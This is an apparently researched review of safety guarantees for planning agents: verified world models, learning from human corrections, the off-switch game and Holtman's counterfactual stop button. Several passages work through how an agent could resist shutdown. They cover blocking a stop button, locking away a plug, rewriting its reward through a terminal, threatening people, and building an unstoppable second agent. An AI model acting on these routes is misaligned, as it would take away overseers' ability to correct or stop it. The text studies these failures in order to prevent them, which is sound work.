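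The condition on W is the hardest to check because engineers have to know a bound on the model's error. Such a bound exists for any continuous error when the states and inputs are bounded, which is why Aswani and colleagues call the condition unrestrictive. Their paper suggests estimating the bound from errors in model fitting, but that estimate may miss conditions absent from the data. If someone opens a window in winter and the room loses an extra 2 degrees per step, the error is outside W and the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers could allow for errors of 2 degrees, but the temperature could then drift up to 4 degrees from the plan, and no plan can stay 4 degrees inside both limits of a range only 6 degrees wide.

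The limits also don't loosen when the learned model improves, so learning improves choices only within the permitted range. Aswani and colleagues chose this to protect against a bad learned model.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for advanced AI systems, including black boxes. Their proposal has three main parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, and produces either a proof that the specification is met or an upper limit on the probability of breaking it.

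The proof applies to the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend comparing the model with observations while the AI runs. If the two don't match, a trustworthy backup should take the system to a safe state. In their example of a self-driving car, the main system follows a full set of driving rules in the situations it was designed for. In other situations, the backup follows a smaller core of safety rules, using a world model that assumes less about the surroundings.

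They give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in the world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. One remedy is to deploy the AI for a limited period and require a new verification before it continues. However, the formula is only as good as the estimate of ε, and it is hard to estimate the chance that a model lacks a mechanism nobody has thought of.

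### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. If the model allows everything that could really happen, a proof that holds for everything the model allows also holds for the real world.

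But if a model allows too many outcomes, nothing useful can be proved from it. The heating controller, for example, could not find a plan under the larger error bound. In the comments on Ammann's post, a critic who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another asks how anyone could model human psychology this way, to show that an AI will not exploit it. A model in which people might do anything would be correct, but no one could use it to show that a piece of advice is harmless.

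Steve Omohundro, another co-author, responds by proposing a narrower use. A DNA synthesis machine could be restricted to sequences on a list approved by a safety board. The software that checks each order would not need a model of biology, because the board would already have judged which sequences are safe. This seems workable, but only where people can list the safe outputs in advance, which they cannot do for a household robot or a general assistant.

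Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate world model must be possible. This shows at most that such a model could exist inside the AI, not that people could read or verify it. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and suggest allowing for a range of behaviours instead. Their better argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

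The guarantee depends on the model being right, and runtime monitoring tests whether it is. The critic from the workshop also says that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That criticism would be fair if "guarantee" meant certainty about the world.

Finally, the same critic calls the proposal "vaporware". Another commenter replies that the proposal was then less than a year old and that several funded projects would test it. One funder is ARIA, a British government research agency, whose Safeguarded AI programme Dalrymple led at first. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, reports that the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification because AI was advancing faster than expected. The programme also now considers timely international agreement on requiring such checks for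 powerful AI less likely, so it focuses on making society more resilient.

The programme runs until the end of 2027 and starts with cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) explains that results are needed sooner if AI will change society sooner, and that feedback is much faster in information technology. It also cites an earlier American defence project, which showed that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, partly because a program's code specifies much of what it will do. Success there would be valuable, but it would be little evidence that anyone can build a good enough model of a home or a hospital. For general-purpose AI acting in such places, Guaranteed Safe AI is still mostly a proposal.

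### Renewing a guarantee after a revision

A guarantee is a proof about a particular model, so it may no longer hold once someone revises the model. If a correct alarm prompted the revision, the guarantee had already failed, because the world was outside the possibilities the proof covered.

Some revisions leave a safety guarantee intact. A worst-case proof for success probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9 also holds for any narrower range inside that one, such as 0.7 to 0.88. Engineers can also change the complex controller in Simplex, or the learned model in Aswani and colleagues' method, because the safety proofs do not rely on either. But if the known model, its error bound or the backup's model was wrong, the corrected version will usually have to allow for cases that the old proof excluded. Engineers then need to set a new error bound, recalculate the recoverable states and the switching rule,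 and verify the backup again.

The machine must also be in a safe position when the new rule takes effect. Suppose the engineers had left out the braking delay and told the module to switch at 8.3 metres. After discovering the delay, they correct this to 9.5 metres. If the update arrives when the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and is 8 metres from the wall, the vehicle is already too close to stop. The new proof does not cover this case, because it holds only if the vehicle starts in a state from which it can still stop. It would be better to install the update while the vehicle is parked. For learned robot controllers, Gao and colleagues likewise require new weights to pass validation before release, and treat activating them on a robot as a separate step.

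Improving a model's accuracy is not enough to renew a guarantee. Wang and colleagues point out that planners can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A revised model can therefore be more accurate on average and still make a dangerous action look acceptable.

Renewing the proof could take too long for an agent that revises its model every few minutes. Ammann's programme aims to build proof software that does not recheck everything after each addition, and to use certificates that are much easier to check than to find. Until a new proof is ready, the agent needs a backup whose guarantee does not depend on the assumption that failed. This is a good reason to base the backup on a model that assumes less, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars.

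## Corrections and commands from people as evidence

A person watching an agent can notice errors that its sensors miss. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and its owner pushes the arm away from a laptop. The robot expected to finish its path undisturbed, so it can learn from the push as it would from any other unexpected outcome. But it first has to work out what the push is evidence of.

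### Facts and goals

The owner may know something about the world that the robot does not, for example that the cup leaks, in which case the robot should revise its world model. Or the cup may be fine, and the owner may care more about the laptop than the robot assumed. The robot should then revise its estimate of what the owner wants.

Confusing the two explanations leads to mistakes later. If the cup leaks but the robot concludes that its owner wants space around laptops, it might carry the same cup over a pile of documents. A robot that wrongly concludes that the cup leaks might fetch a new cup and carry it over the laptop.

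The robot cannot tell from the push alone which explanation is right, because the owner's reason for pushing depends on the chance of a spill multiplied by the harm it would do. An owner who sees a 10% chance of a spill with a harm of 100 has the same reason to push as one who sees a 50% chance of a spill with a harm of 20. This is another identifiability problem, and again a different test helps more than repeating the same one. The robot can check for a leak by holding the cup over a sink. To learn about the owner's goals, it has to ask the owner or observe their other choices.

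The person can also be wrong about the facts. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes the Fetch robot, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this might tell the robot to save time by skipping the tucking. The robot may fall if it treats the order as a preference for speed, and it will delete a true precondition from its model if it treats the order as a fact about driving. It would do better to explain why it tucks its arm.

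### Building a planning model with an expert

A program can use a factual correction like other observations, as long as it allows for human mistakes. In *Incremental Domain Model Acquisition with a Human in the Loop*, Lindsay and Petrick start with an empty planning model and an expert who knows the domain. In each round, the expert sets a problem and the program tries to solve it with its current model. The expert checks the plan and marks the step where it would fail. If the program finds no plan or a bad one, the expert types in a plan.

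A correct model must allow the steps before the mark in a marked plan and rule out the sequence as a whole. Plans that the expert types are weaker evidence, because people make mistakes when they type. In the paper's example, someone who means to move a truck from location 2 to location 3 enters "box 1" as the starting point. The program records which actions can follow each other for the same object, such as unloading a box after loading it. It labels a pair "maybe" if the pair appears only in typed plans, and "yes" if it appears in the approved part of a checked plan. The program then searches for a model that includes every "yes" pair and explains why the rejected plans fail.

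The method treats the expert's checks as reliable, so it would add a wrong mark to the model as if it were certain. Lindsay and Petrick report only a preliminary evaluation, on a standard planning problem called Gripper.

Language-model agents often fail to learn from corrections. In *HierarchiCraft*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025) watched ten people use existing agents. One agent was asked to book a hotel for 4–12 July but chose 9–12 July. After a correction, it chose 4 July to 12 August. The paper's system turns corrections into procedures with explicit preconditions, which a planner can reuse in later tasks. This makes corrections last, but if the system stored a wish that applied to only one trip as a general precondition, the planner would treat it as a fact in every later plan.

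### Model reconciliation

In Lindsay and Petrick's work, the expert has the right model and the program has to correct its own. Chakraborti and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the robot's plan is right but makes no sense to the person watching. The plan is optimal in the robot's model, but not in the person's idea of that model. An explanation is a set of changes to the person's idea of the model that makes the plan optimal there too.

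Suppose Fetch has to take a block to another location. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. The person expects the same plan without the tucking. Their models differ in three facts:

1. Driving requires a tucked arm.
2. Driving requires a lowered torso.
3. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The program starts from the person's model, changes one fact at a time and replans after each change until the robot's plan is the best available. Here, fact 1 is enough. Telling the person all three facts would also work, but for a robot with hundreds of rules, a full list would be too long to be useful.

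The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they hear about fact 2 but not fact 3, they will expect a separate step to lower the torso, and the robot's plan will seem impossible. Giving them either facts 1 and 3 or facts 2 and 3 avoids this problem. A program that compares only length cannot choose between these two pairs, but people may prefer one. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

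Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the program knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the program does. They allow only changes that bring the person's model closer to the robot's, so the search cannot show that the person is right. They do mention that the person could respond to an explanation by getting the robot's model changed. Prompting such corrections may be the best use of the method for an agent whose own model is in doubt, because each difference it finds is a specific claim that someone can check. For example, if an engineer has since given Fetch a heavier base, fact 1 may be out of date.

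The same comparison could help separate facts from goals. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) points out that preferences could count as part of the model. The robot and the person might then find that they agree on all three facts but that the person would accept some risk of a fall to save time.

### The β model of corrections

To infer goals from a correction, a robot needs an assumption about how people choose corrections. The usual one is that the probability of a correction u rises exponentially with its value V under the person's goals θ:

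P(u | θ, β) = exp(β V(u, θ)) / Σ exp(β V(u′, θ)),

where the sum runs over all the corrections the person could have made. The number β describes how reliably people choose the best correction. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best one.

Many methods fix β in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) estimate it together with the person's goals. If the best estimate of β is low for every goal the robot can represent, the person's actions look random under all of them. The person is more likely to want something the robot cannot represent than to be acting at random, so a low β is a sign that the robot's set of possible goals is misspecified.

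Suppose a robot believes that its owner wants either to keep the cup low over the table or to keep it away from the laptop, and considers the two equally likely. The owner can push the arm down, push it sideways or tilt the cup. Pushing down is worth 1 to an owner who cares about height, and pushing sideways is worth 1 to an owner who cares about the laptop. Tilting lowers the cup slightly, so it is worth 0.3 to an owner who cares about height. All other combinations of action and preference are worth 0. The owner actually wants the cup upright, a possibility the robot has not considered, and tilts it three times.

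| Goal that the robot considers | Probability of one tilt if β = 3 | Probability of one tilt if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup low | 10% | 33% |
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | 5% | 33% |

A robot that assumes β = 3 finds tilting unlikely under both goals, but about 2.3 times as likely if the owner wants the cup low. After three tilts, it is 92% sure that the owner wants the cup low, which is wrong. A robot that starts undecided between β = 3 and β = 0 becomes 98% sure that β is 0 after the same three tilts. Its probability that the owner wants the cup low rises only from 50% to 51%, because people who push at random reveal nothing about their goals.

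### Testing β on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could explain their movements by three goals: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the robot's goals, β was low for all three.

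The method's confidence was also sometimes too high and sometimes too low. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, although the robot could infer the goal from all 12 together. A low β can mean that the robot is wrong about how people pursue a goal, rather than that the goal is missing from its model. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two.

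When someone pushes the robot during a task, it has to respond almost immediately, so it uses a faster estimate:

β̂ = k / (2λ (|u|² − |u*|²)).

u is the actual push, and u* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot represents. The constants are k, the number of dimensions of a push, and λ, the weight people give to their own effort. If someone pushes hard sideways and the only effect the robot can represent is a slight drop in height, a much smaller push straight down would have had the same effect, so β̂ is low. In recordings from 12 more people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot represented the feature the person was correcting.

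In the final experiment, another 12 people corrected the arm while it learned, once with a fixed β and once with an estimated one. The two versions did about equally well when the robot could represent what people wanted, but when it could not, the version that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour. Participants also reported that this version learned fewer things they had not meant to teach, though they did not find it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a low β only makes the robot learn less from a correction and does not supply the missing goal.

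The approach has so far worked only with a handful of possible goals. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a richer set of goals can nearly always find one that fits a single correction, so it would need many varied corrections to notice that no goal fits them all.

### The off-switch game

A correction can also be an order to stop. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent such orders, since it cannot reach the goal once switched off. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it or shut it down, even when it would by default have an incentive to resist (full definition in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020). Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that uncertainty about the goal can remove this incentive.

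In their game, a robot is considering an action with value U to a person, and it is uncertain about U. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow the action or switch the robot off. A rational person who knows U allows the action only if U is positive. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is therefore

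Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. If the person allows the action, it is probably good, and if they press the switch, the robot has avoided doing harm.

Suppose the action gains 10 if it is good and loses 20 if it is bad, and the person is equally likely to make the wrong decision in either case.

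| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the robot is more certain, fewer human errors are enough to make acting at once the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think acting at once is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also show that designers cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

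Later work has relaxed the assumptions about the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error with the β formula and the robot's beliefs with a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any distribution of beliefs and errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) again finds that a robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. With a less rational person, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty is not sufficient, as the first row of the table shows for a person who errs more than a third of the time.

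The game also has only one decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the off switch, find out what the person wants and then decide for itself.

### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens as a robot learns from many orders. If someone always prefers coffee but presses the button for tea by mistake one time in five, a robot that obeys every order serves the right drink 80% of the time. A robot that goes by the majority of five orders is right 94% of the time, and with more orders it is almost always right.

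Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a robot has a correct model of how the person's orders depend on their preferences, acting on its best estimate of those preferences is on average at least as good as obeying, and better unless the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. The robot's deference in the off-switch game therefore fades as it becomes more certain.

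The result reverses when the robot's model lacks a relevant feature. Suppose the person wants coffee during the day and tea in the evening, and one order in five comes in the evening. The robot sees the same mix of orders as before, but none of them is a mistake. An obedient robot is always right, while a robot with no feature for the time of day serves coffee every time and is right only 80% of the time. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than an obedient robot. The paper therefore recommends giving a robot too many features rather than too few. But this could make other gaps harder to detect, since a richer model can explain almost any single correction.

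The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in the simulations, and checks whether it can explain each one separately. For example, a robot that knows only the size of a cup, and assumes that people want either as much coffee as possible or as little as possible, can never explain an order for a medium cup. If the robot finds too many orders it can't explain, it continues to obey. In the simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did not hinder the others. But it would not help with the tea, because each order for tea makes sense for someone who likes tea.

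A robot can learn only so much from orders, even if its model is right and the person is perfectly rational. Suppose someone who wants to protect the laptop has only one good route for the cup, while someone who doesn't mind risking it has two equally good ones. Seeing its owner choose the safe route can then raise the robot's probability that the owner wants to protect the laptop from 50% to at most 67%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this limit and links it to incorrigibility. As a solution, it proposes that people choose actions that teach the robot something, and that the robot interpret those actions as chosen to teach it.

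When a robot cannot explain a correction, one option that Bobu and colleagues list is to ignore it and carry on, whereas Milli and colleagues' robot obeys. But a robot can follow a correction without learning from it. If it doesn't know why its owner pushed it away from the laptop, it can move away, leave its estimate of the owner's goals unchanged and ask for the reason. This usually takes little effort, and ignoring the owner could do serious damage.

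### When deference fails

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that uncertainty about goals is a poor safeguard against programming errors. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so it ignores any order to take the safe one. In half of these cases, the person loses 50. Averaged over all games, this is a loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the person gains from the other cases.

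Adding a shutdown order does not help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot is certain that continuing is worth more. The order can change the robot's estimate of θ, but the robot will still value continuing above 0. The theorem from the off-switch game does not apply, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's goals are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

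The example depends on the robot having no doubt about the sign. Suppose the faulty robot gave a 1% probability to the correct formula, and the person ordered a shutdown in 99.5% of the cases where continuing would do harm and, by mistake, in 0.5% of the others. A shutdown order would then raise the robot's probability of losing 50 from 0.5% to 50%. Continuing would have an expected value of about −11, so the robot would shut down.

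A little uncertainty about the right thing is therefore enough to keep the robot open to correction, but its designers have to build that uncertainty in. Carey argues that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and goals is intractable. This is the qualification problem applied to goals. The test for missing features has the same weakness, since a robot that can detect one kind of error may still resist correction when it has another.

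Carey would rather rely on one small, verified module that shuts the robot down on command. In his example, this makes the game worth 0.9 to a person who orders the safe action and then orders a shutdown if the robot disobeys. Simplex is based on similar reasoning, since its safety does not depend on the part most likely to be wrong. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise keeps the off switch outside the function that its agent learns.

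But a faulty robot that plans ahead will avoid the switch if it can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can shut it down. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct robot shut down, so it does nothing useful. Carey also considers a reward equal to what the robot would have gained by continuing. This works if the robot gets slightly less reward by avoiding the switch than by allowing it, but fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts. A shutdown module therefore protects people only if the robot cannot avoid the situations in which they could use it.

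## Inspecting and editing the model an agent plans with

Carey's shutdown module fails if the robot can foresee a shutdown and plan to avoid it. Engineers could instead alter the model the robot plans with, so that avoiding a shutdown gains it nothing. They would need to know which part of the model to alter, and a grey-box design gives them some parts whose meaning they know.

### What an overseer can do with named parts

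Suppose the braking vehicle's model has two named constants, the friction μ and the delay t, and a learned residual r:

d = v² / (2μg) + v × t + r(v)

Before the vehicle brakes from 10 m/s, the model predicts a stop in 8.5 metres, which anyone can check with a tape measure. If the vehicle takes 10 metres, an engineer can check three terms in the equation. A wrong μ points to the road or the tyres, a wrong t to the brakes, and a large r to something the equation leaves out. Chu and colleagues recommend keeping the world model separate from the planner for a similar reason. If one network does both jobs, it is hard to tell whether a bad action came from a wrong prediction, a wrong objective or a poor search.

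An overseer can also review a revision before the vehicle uses it, which matters because errors can persist through later updates, as Wang and colleagues warn. If the agent proposes to lower μ from 0.70 to 0.60, someone who has measured the road's friction can reject the change and look for another cause. If the agent proposed a new set of network weights instead, the reviewer could only test the network's predictions.

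Finally, engineers can lock parts of the model so that learning cannot change them. They might fix g at 9.81 and keep r from going negative, so that the learned part can lengthen a predicted stop but not shorten it. However, a lock also prevents learning from correcting a value that is wrong or becomes wrong, such as a μ locked at 0.7 when the road freezes.

All this assumes that each named part of the model represents what its name suggests. When the equation left out the delay, the fitted friction came out too low, and a reviewer who took that value as the actual friction would have inspected the tyres instead of the brakes.

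### Planning in an altered copy of the world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Holtman (2021) uses a hand-written part of the model to make a stop button safe. The agent learns a model from data but plans in a copy that its engineers have deliberately made false in one respect. It then carries out the chosen action in the real world.

The design is a causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a function that calculates its value from its causes. In Holtman's introductory example, two variables are dice and a third is their sum. If someone replaces the function for the red die with one that always gives 6, and leaves the functions for the green die and the sum unchanged, the graph describes a different game. For the same throw of the green die, the new sum is higher than the original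 five times out of six.

The agent's graph has much larger variables. One variable stands for the entire state of the agent's surroundings at one time step, and another for the agent's action. Engineers draw the arrows and write some of the functions by hand. The learning system supplies only the function L, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The graph is therefore a grey-box model, with a small hand-written structure around a large learned function.

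At each time step, the agent goes through the following steps:

1. It adds its latest observation to its records and updates L.
2. It builds a "planning world" from the current state, L and its reward function, leaving out the mechanism that stops it.
3. It finds the best course of action in the planning world.
4. It takes the first action of that course in the real world, unless the stop mechanism is on.

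In symbols, the real agent's action is

π(o, s, m) = π\*(s) if m = go, and "do nothing" if m = stop,

where o is the agent's record of observations, s is the current state and π\* is the best policy in the planning world. The mode m switches to "stop" for good when someone presses the button. It also switches if the agent has run for longer than a set time, or if the total reward it expects in the planning world exceeds a limit. The reward limit should catch an agent that suddenly becomes much more powerful than anyone expected.

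### The stop button in numbers

Suppose a robot has ten hours to make paperclips and can make 10 an hour. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the stop button after the first hour. The robot could instead spend the first hour blocking the button and then work undisturbed for nine hours.

With an accurate model, the robot expects 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 paperclips if it starts work at once, and 90 if it blocks the button first. In the altered model, someone still presses the button half the time, but the robot can keep working afterwards, so it expects 100 if it starts at once.

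| Model the robot plans with | Start work at once | Block the button first |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 55 | 90 |
| Altered | 100 | 90 |

With the accurate model, the robot blocks the button whenever the chance of a press is above one in nine. With the altered model, starting work is better by 10 paperclips, whatever the chance of a press. The robot therefore starts work, and if someone presses the real button, it stops.

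The robot can know about the button and correctly predict that someone is about to press it. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to be uncertain about its goal. Holtman argues that only the agent in the planning world maximises the reward, and that the button doesn't threaten that agent's goal. In Holtman's view, the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see the button as a threat and remove it confuses the agent in the planning world with the robot.

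The same method can protect a terminal through which people correct the agent's reward function. In Holtman's example, the agent can either make 10 paperclips in a time step or spend the step typing in a new reward function that pays 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per step. Over two steps, an agent with an accurate model expects 20 from making paperclips and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ from changing its reward function first, so it goes to the terminal. It would do so even if it had to fight people and had only a 1% chance of winning.

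In the altered model, the current reward function applies to all future steps, whatever anyone types. Typing is then worth at most 10 over the two steps, so the agent makes paperclips. When people enter a new reward function, the real agent uses it in the next model it plans with.

### Why the learned part can stay unreadable

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned this design in online discussions with Holtman. Byrnes expects a powerful agent to learn its whole world model, including many concepts no engineer has labelled. Engineers would have to find the idea "I get turned off" before they could remove it, and the agent might represent it in four unconnected ways or work it out again after they deleted it.

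Holtman replied that engineers don't have to find it, or look inside L at all, because they write the frame of the planning world by hand, and the frame determines whether a pressed button stops the agent. He added that his design does not rely on secrecy, since a curious agent would probably discover a hidden off switch eventually.

This reply works well for the stop button because engineers built the connection between the button and the agent's commands, so they know where to cut it in the model. The planning world still needs a few points that people can interpret. For example, the reward function must find the number of paperclips in each predicted state. Holtman therefore requires the learning system to predict certain sensor readings in a known format.

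Overseers can use these readings too. If there are alarm sensors around the agent's computer, for example, overseers could add up the predicted chances of a break-in from step 50 to step 500 of the agent's plan, and stop the agent before it reaches those steps.

Byrnes also asked whether L might contain a second copy of the off switch and its consequences. Holtman expects L to include the switch, but thinks a good learning system is very unlikely to include the switch's power to stop the agent. He conceded that some large learning errors would bring the problem back. For example, if L wrongly predicted that pressing the switch would detonate explosives in the paperclip factory, the agent would have a reason to protect the switch. The agent should therefore start with a reasonably accurate model.

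There is reason to expect at least one such error. After someone presses the button, the real agent does nothing, so its records contain almost no examples of it acting while the button is pressed. Two explanations fit these records equally well. Either the robot stood still because it sent no commands, or a pressed button keeps it still whatever commands it sends. If L contains the second explanation, the stop button works again in the planning world, and the robot will expect 55 paperclips from starting work and 90 from blocking the button.

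Holtman discusses the general form of this problem. A model can fit every past observation while ignoring the agent's commands, for example by predicting what the agent's own computer will do. He relies on a preference for simpler models and on random exploratory actions to rule such models out. But the agent doesn't explore after a stop, so engineers would have to collect the missing data themselves, for example by disconnecting the stop mechanism in a closed test area and letting the robot move with the button pressed.

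An engineer who found the button inside L and confirmed that the model represents "button pressed" correctly might still not know what the model predicts will happen next. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that people may be able to read a variable from a model's internal state even when the model predicts the wrong result of changing that variable. Testing the model's predictions directly, for many combinations of states and commands, is more useful than finding the variable.

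### When a false model leads to bad decisions

A robot that plans as if nobody could stop it will sometimes plan badly. Suppose it can do three one-hour jobs worth 10 each, or one three-hour job that is worth 40 if finished and nothing otherwise. If there is an 80% chance of a stop after the first hour, the short jobs are worth 14 on average and the long job only 8. But the robot plans as if no stop can happen, so it compares 30 with 40 and starts the long job.

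An unfinished job can also be dangerous, for example if the robot has just put a pan of oil on a hot stove. One commenter on Holtman's work raised the extreme case in which a safeguard stops an agent after it has released something hazardous that it planned to keep under control. Holtman suggests that a more advanced design could follow a prepared shutdown routine instead of doing nothing. This would help with the stove, but nobody can prepare a routine for every plan the agent might start.

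The behavior of people in the planning world can also lead the robot to make itself harder to stop. Suppose they press the button, see that the robot keeps working, and pull its plug an hour later. The robot now expects an average of 60 paperclips if it starts work at once, because half the time it loses power after two hours. It expects 90 if it spends the first hour locking the plug away, so it does that. The real button still works, but people have lost another way to stop the robot. Holtman reports a similar effect in simulations of an agent with an input terminal, where the people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal did not work.

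The robot may also have an indirect reason to block the button. Holtman considers an agent that threatens people to make them produce paperclips. If its model of people is accurate, it may predict that threats work better when nobody can reach the button. The altered model removes only the direct gain from avoiding a stop, so this indirect reason remains. The limit on expected reward might prevent such a plan, but only if the agent expects the plan to produce enough paperclips.

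Removing the agent's reason to fight the stop mechanism doesn't give it a reason to keep the mechanism intact. The agent could, for example, scrap the input terminal and turn the metal into paperclips. Holtman proposes placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper metal nearby. To protect the computer itself, he suggests alarm sensors and a penalty of, say, 200 times the most the agent could gain by tampering. Even if the agent had a 99% chance of evading the sensors, the expected penalty would be twice the possible gain.

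An agent may also act on knowledge outside its planning model. In Holtman's design, every action comes from the planning world, so knowledge held elsewhere has no influence. Many language-model agents do not work this way. Memento 3's language model chooses some actions itself, and its weights may contain the fact that a stopped agent achieves nothing. Deleting this fact from the Python program would not remove it from the weights.

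Even a pure planner could build a second agent, which would probably lack the stop mechanism because including one would not help produce more paperclips. Holtman describes stopping such agents in an emergency as an unsolved problem. He concludes that no mechanism can reduce the risk to zero and that a powerful agent needs several independent safeguards.

### Proposals to make the whole model understandable

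In a second discussion, Byrnes asked about another kind of protected part, a hand-written model of people that an agent's concern for human welfare would refer to. The agent might apply this model to teddy bears. It might also ignore the model and build its own from new, unlabelled concepts, in which case it would disregard the welfare of some or all people.

Holtman answered that he was not proposing to hand-code millions of concepts, and that his method was not meant for editing opaque networks of them. This leaves Byrnes's problem unsolved. Engineers do not need to understand L to cut a connection they built, but they cannot lock a concept that exists only inside L. To protect the agent's idea of a person, they would have to read the learned part.

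*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that it would be enough to understand an AI's world model, even if its goals and plans stayed opaque. People could then define a goal in terms of the model's own concepts, discard the rest of the AI and train a new planner on the model. The essay also argues that world models are probably easier to decode than goals, partly because many other parts of an AI have to use them, which requires a consistent format.

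Current language models give little support for this. According to the essay, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model answered questions about the tower as if it were in Rome, but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. This is the problem Byrnes described, in which the same fact exists in several unconnected forms. The essay argues that more capable AIs will need a unified world model, because a change in one area can affect any other. That may be true, but an overseer cannot yet rely on a model being unified.

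A more direct approach is to build the model in a readable form from the start. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposes the most ambitious version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He later co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. In his plan, AI systems write most of a formal world model, and people review it much as programmers review code. A group of people should together understand the whole model as well as people understand existing science.

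Version-control software would record every change, who has reviewed it, and where reviewers disagree or defer to someone else. Other AI systems would search for events that the model allows but people would find very surprising. This seems a good way to find errors because a reviewer can judge a strange prediction more easily than a page of equations.

Holtman makes the planning model false on purpose, whereas davidad wants a cautious model that allows for a range of possible worlds, as in Guaranteed Safe AI. With davidad's approach, nobody would need to hide the stop button from the planner, but safety would depend on how well people had specified the acceptable outcomes.

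One sceptical question about the plan is how people could check such a model when they struggle to evaluate formal statements of even a few hundred lines. davidad points to Google's codebase, where at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines. This shows that an organisation can review a huge text piece by piece, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would notice when pieces that each look reasonable add up to a wrong prediction. He also hopes AI assistants will help, but warns that reading their explanations cannot replace understanding the model, because the explanations are often untrue.

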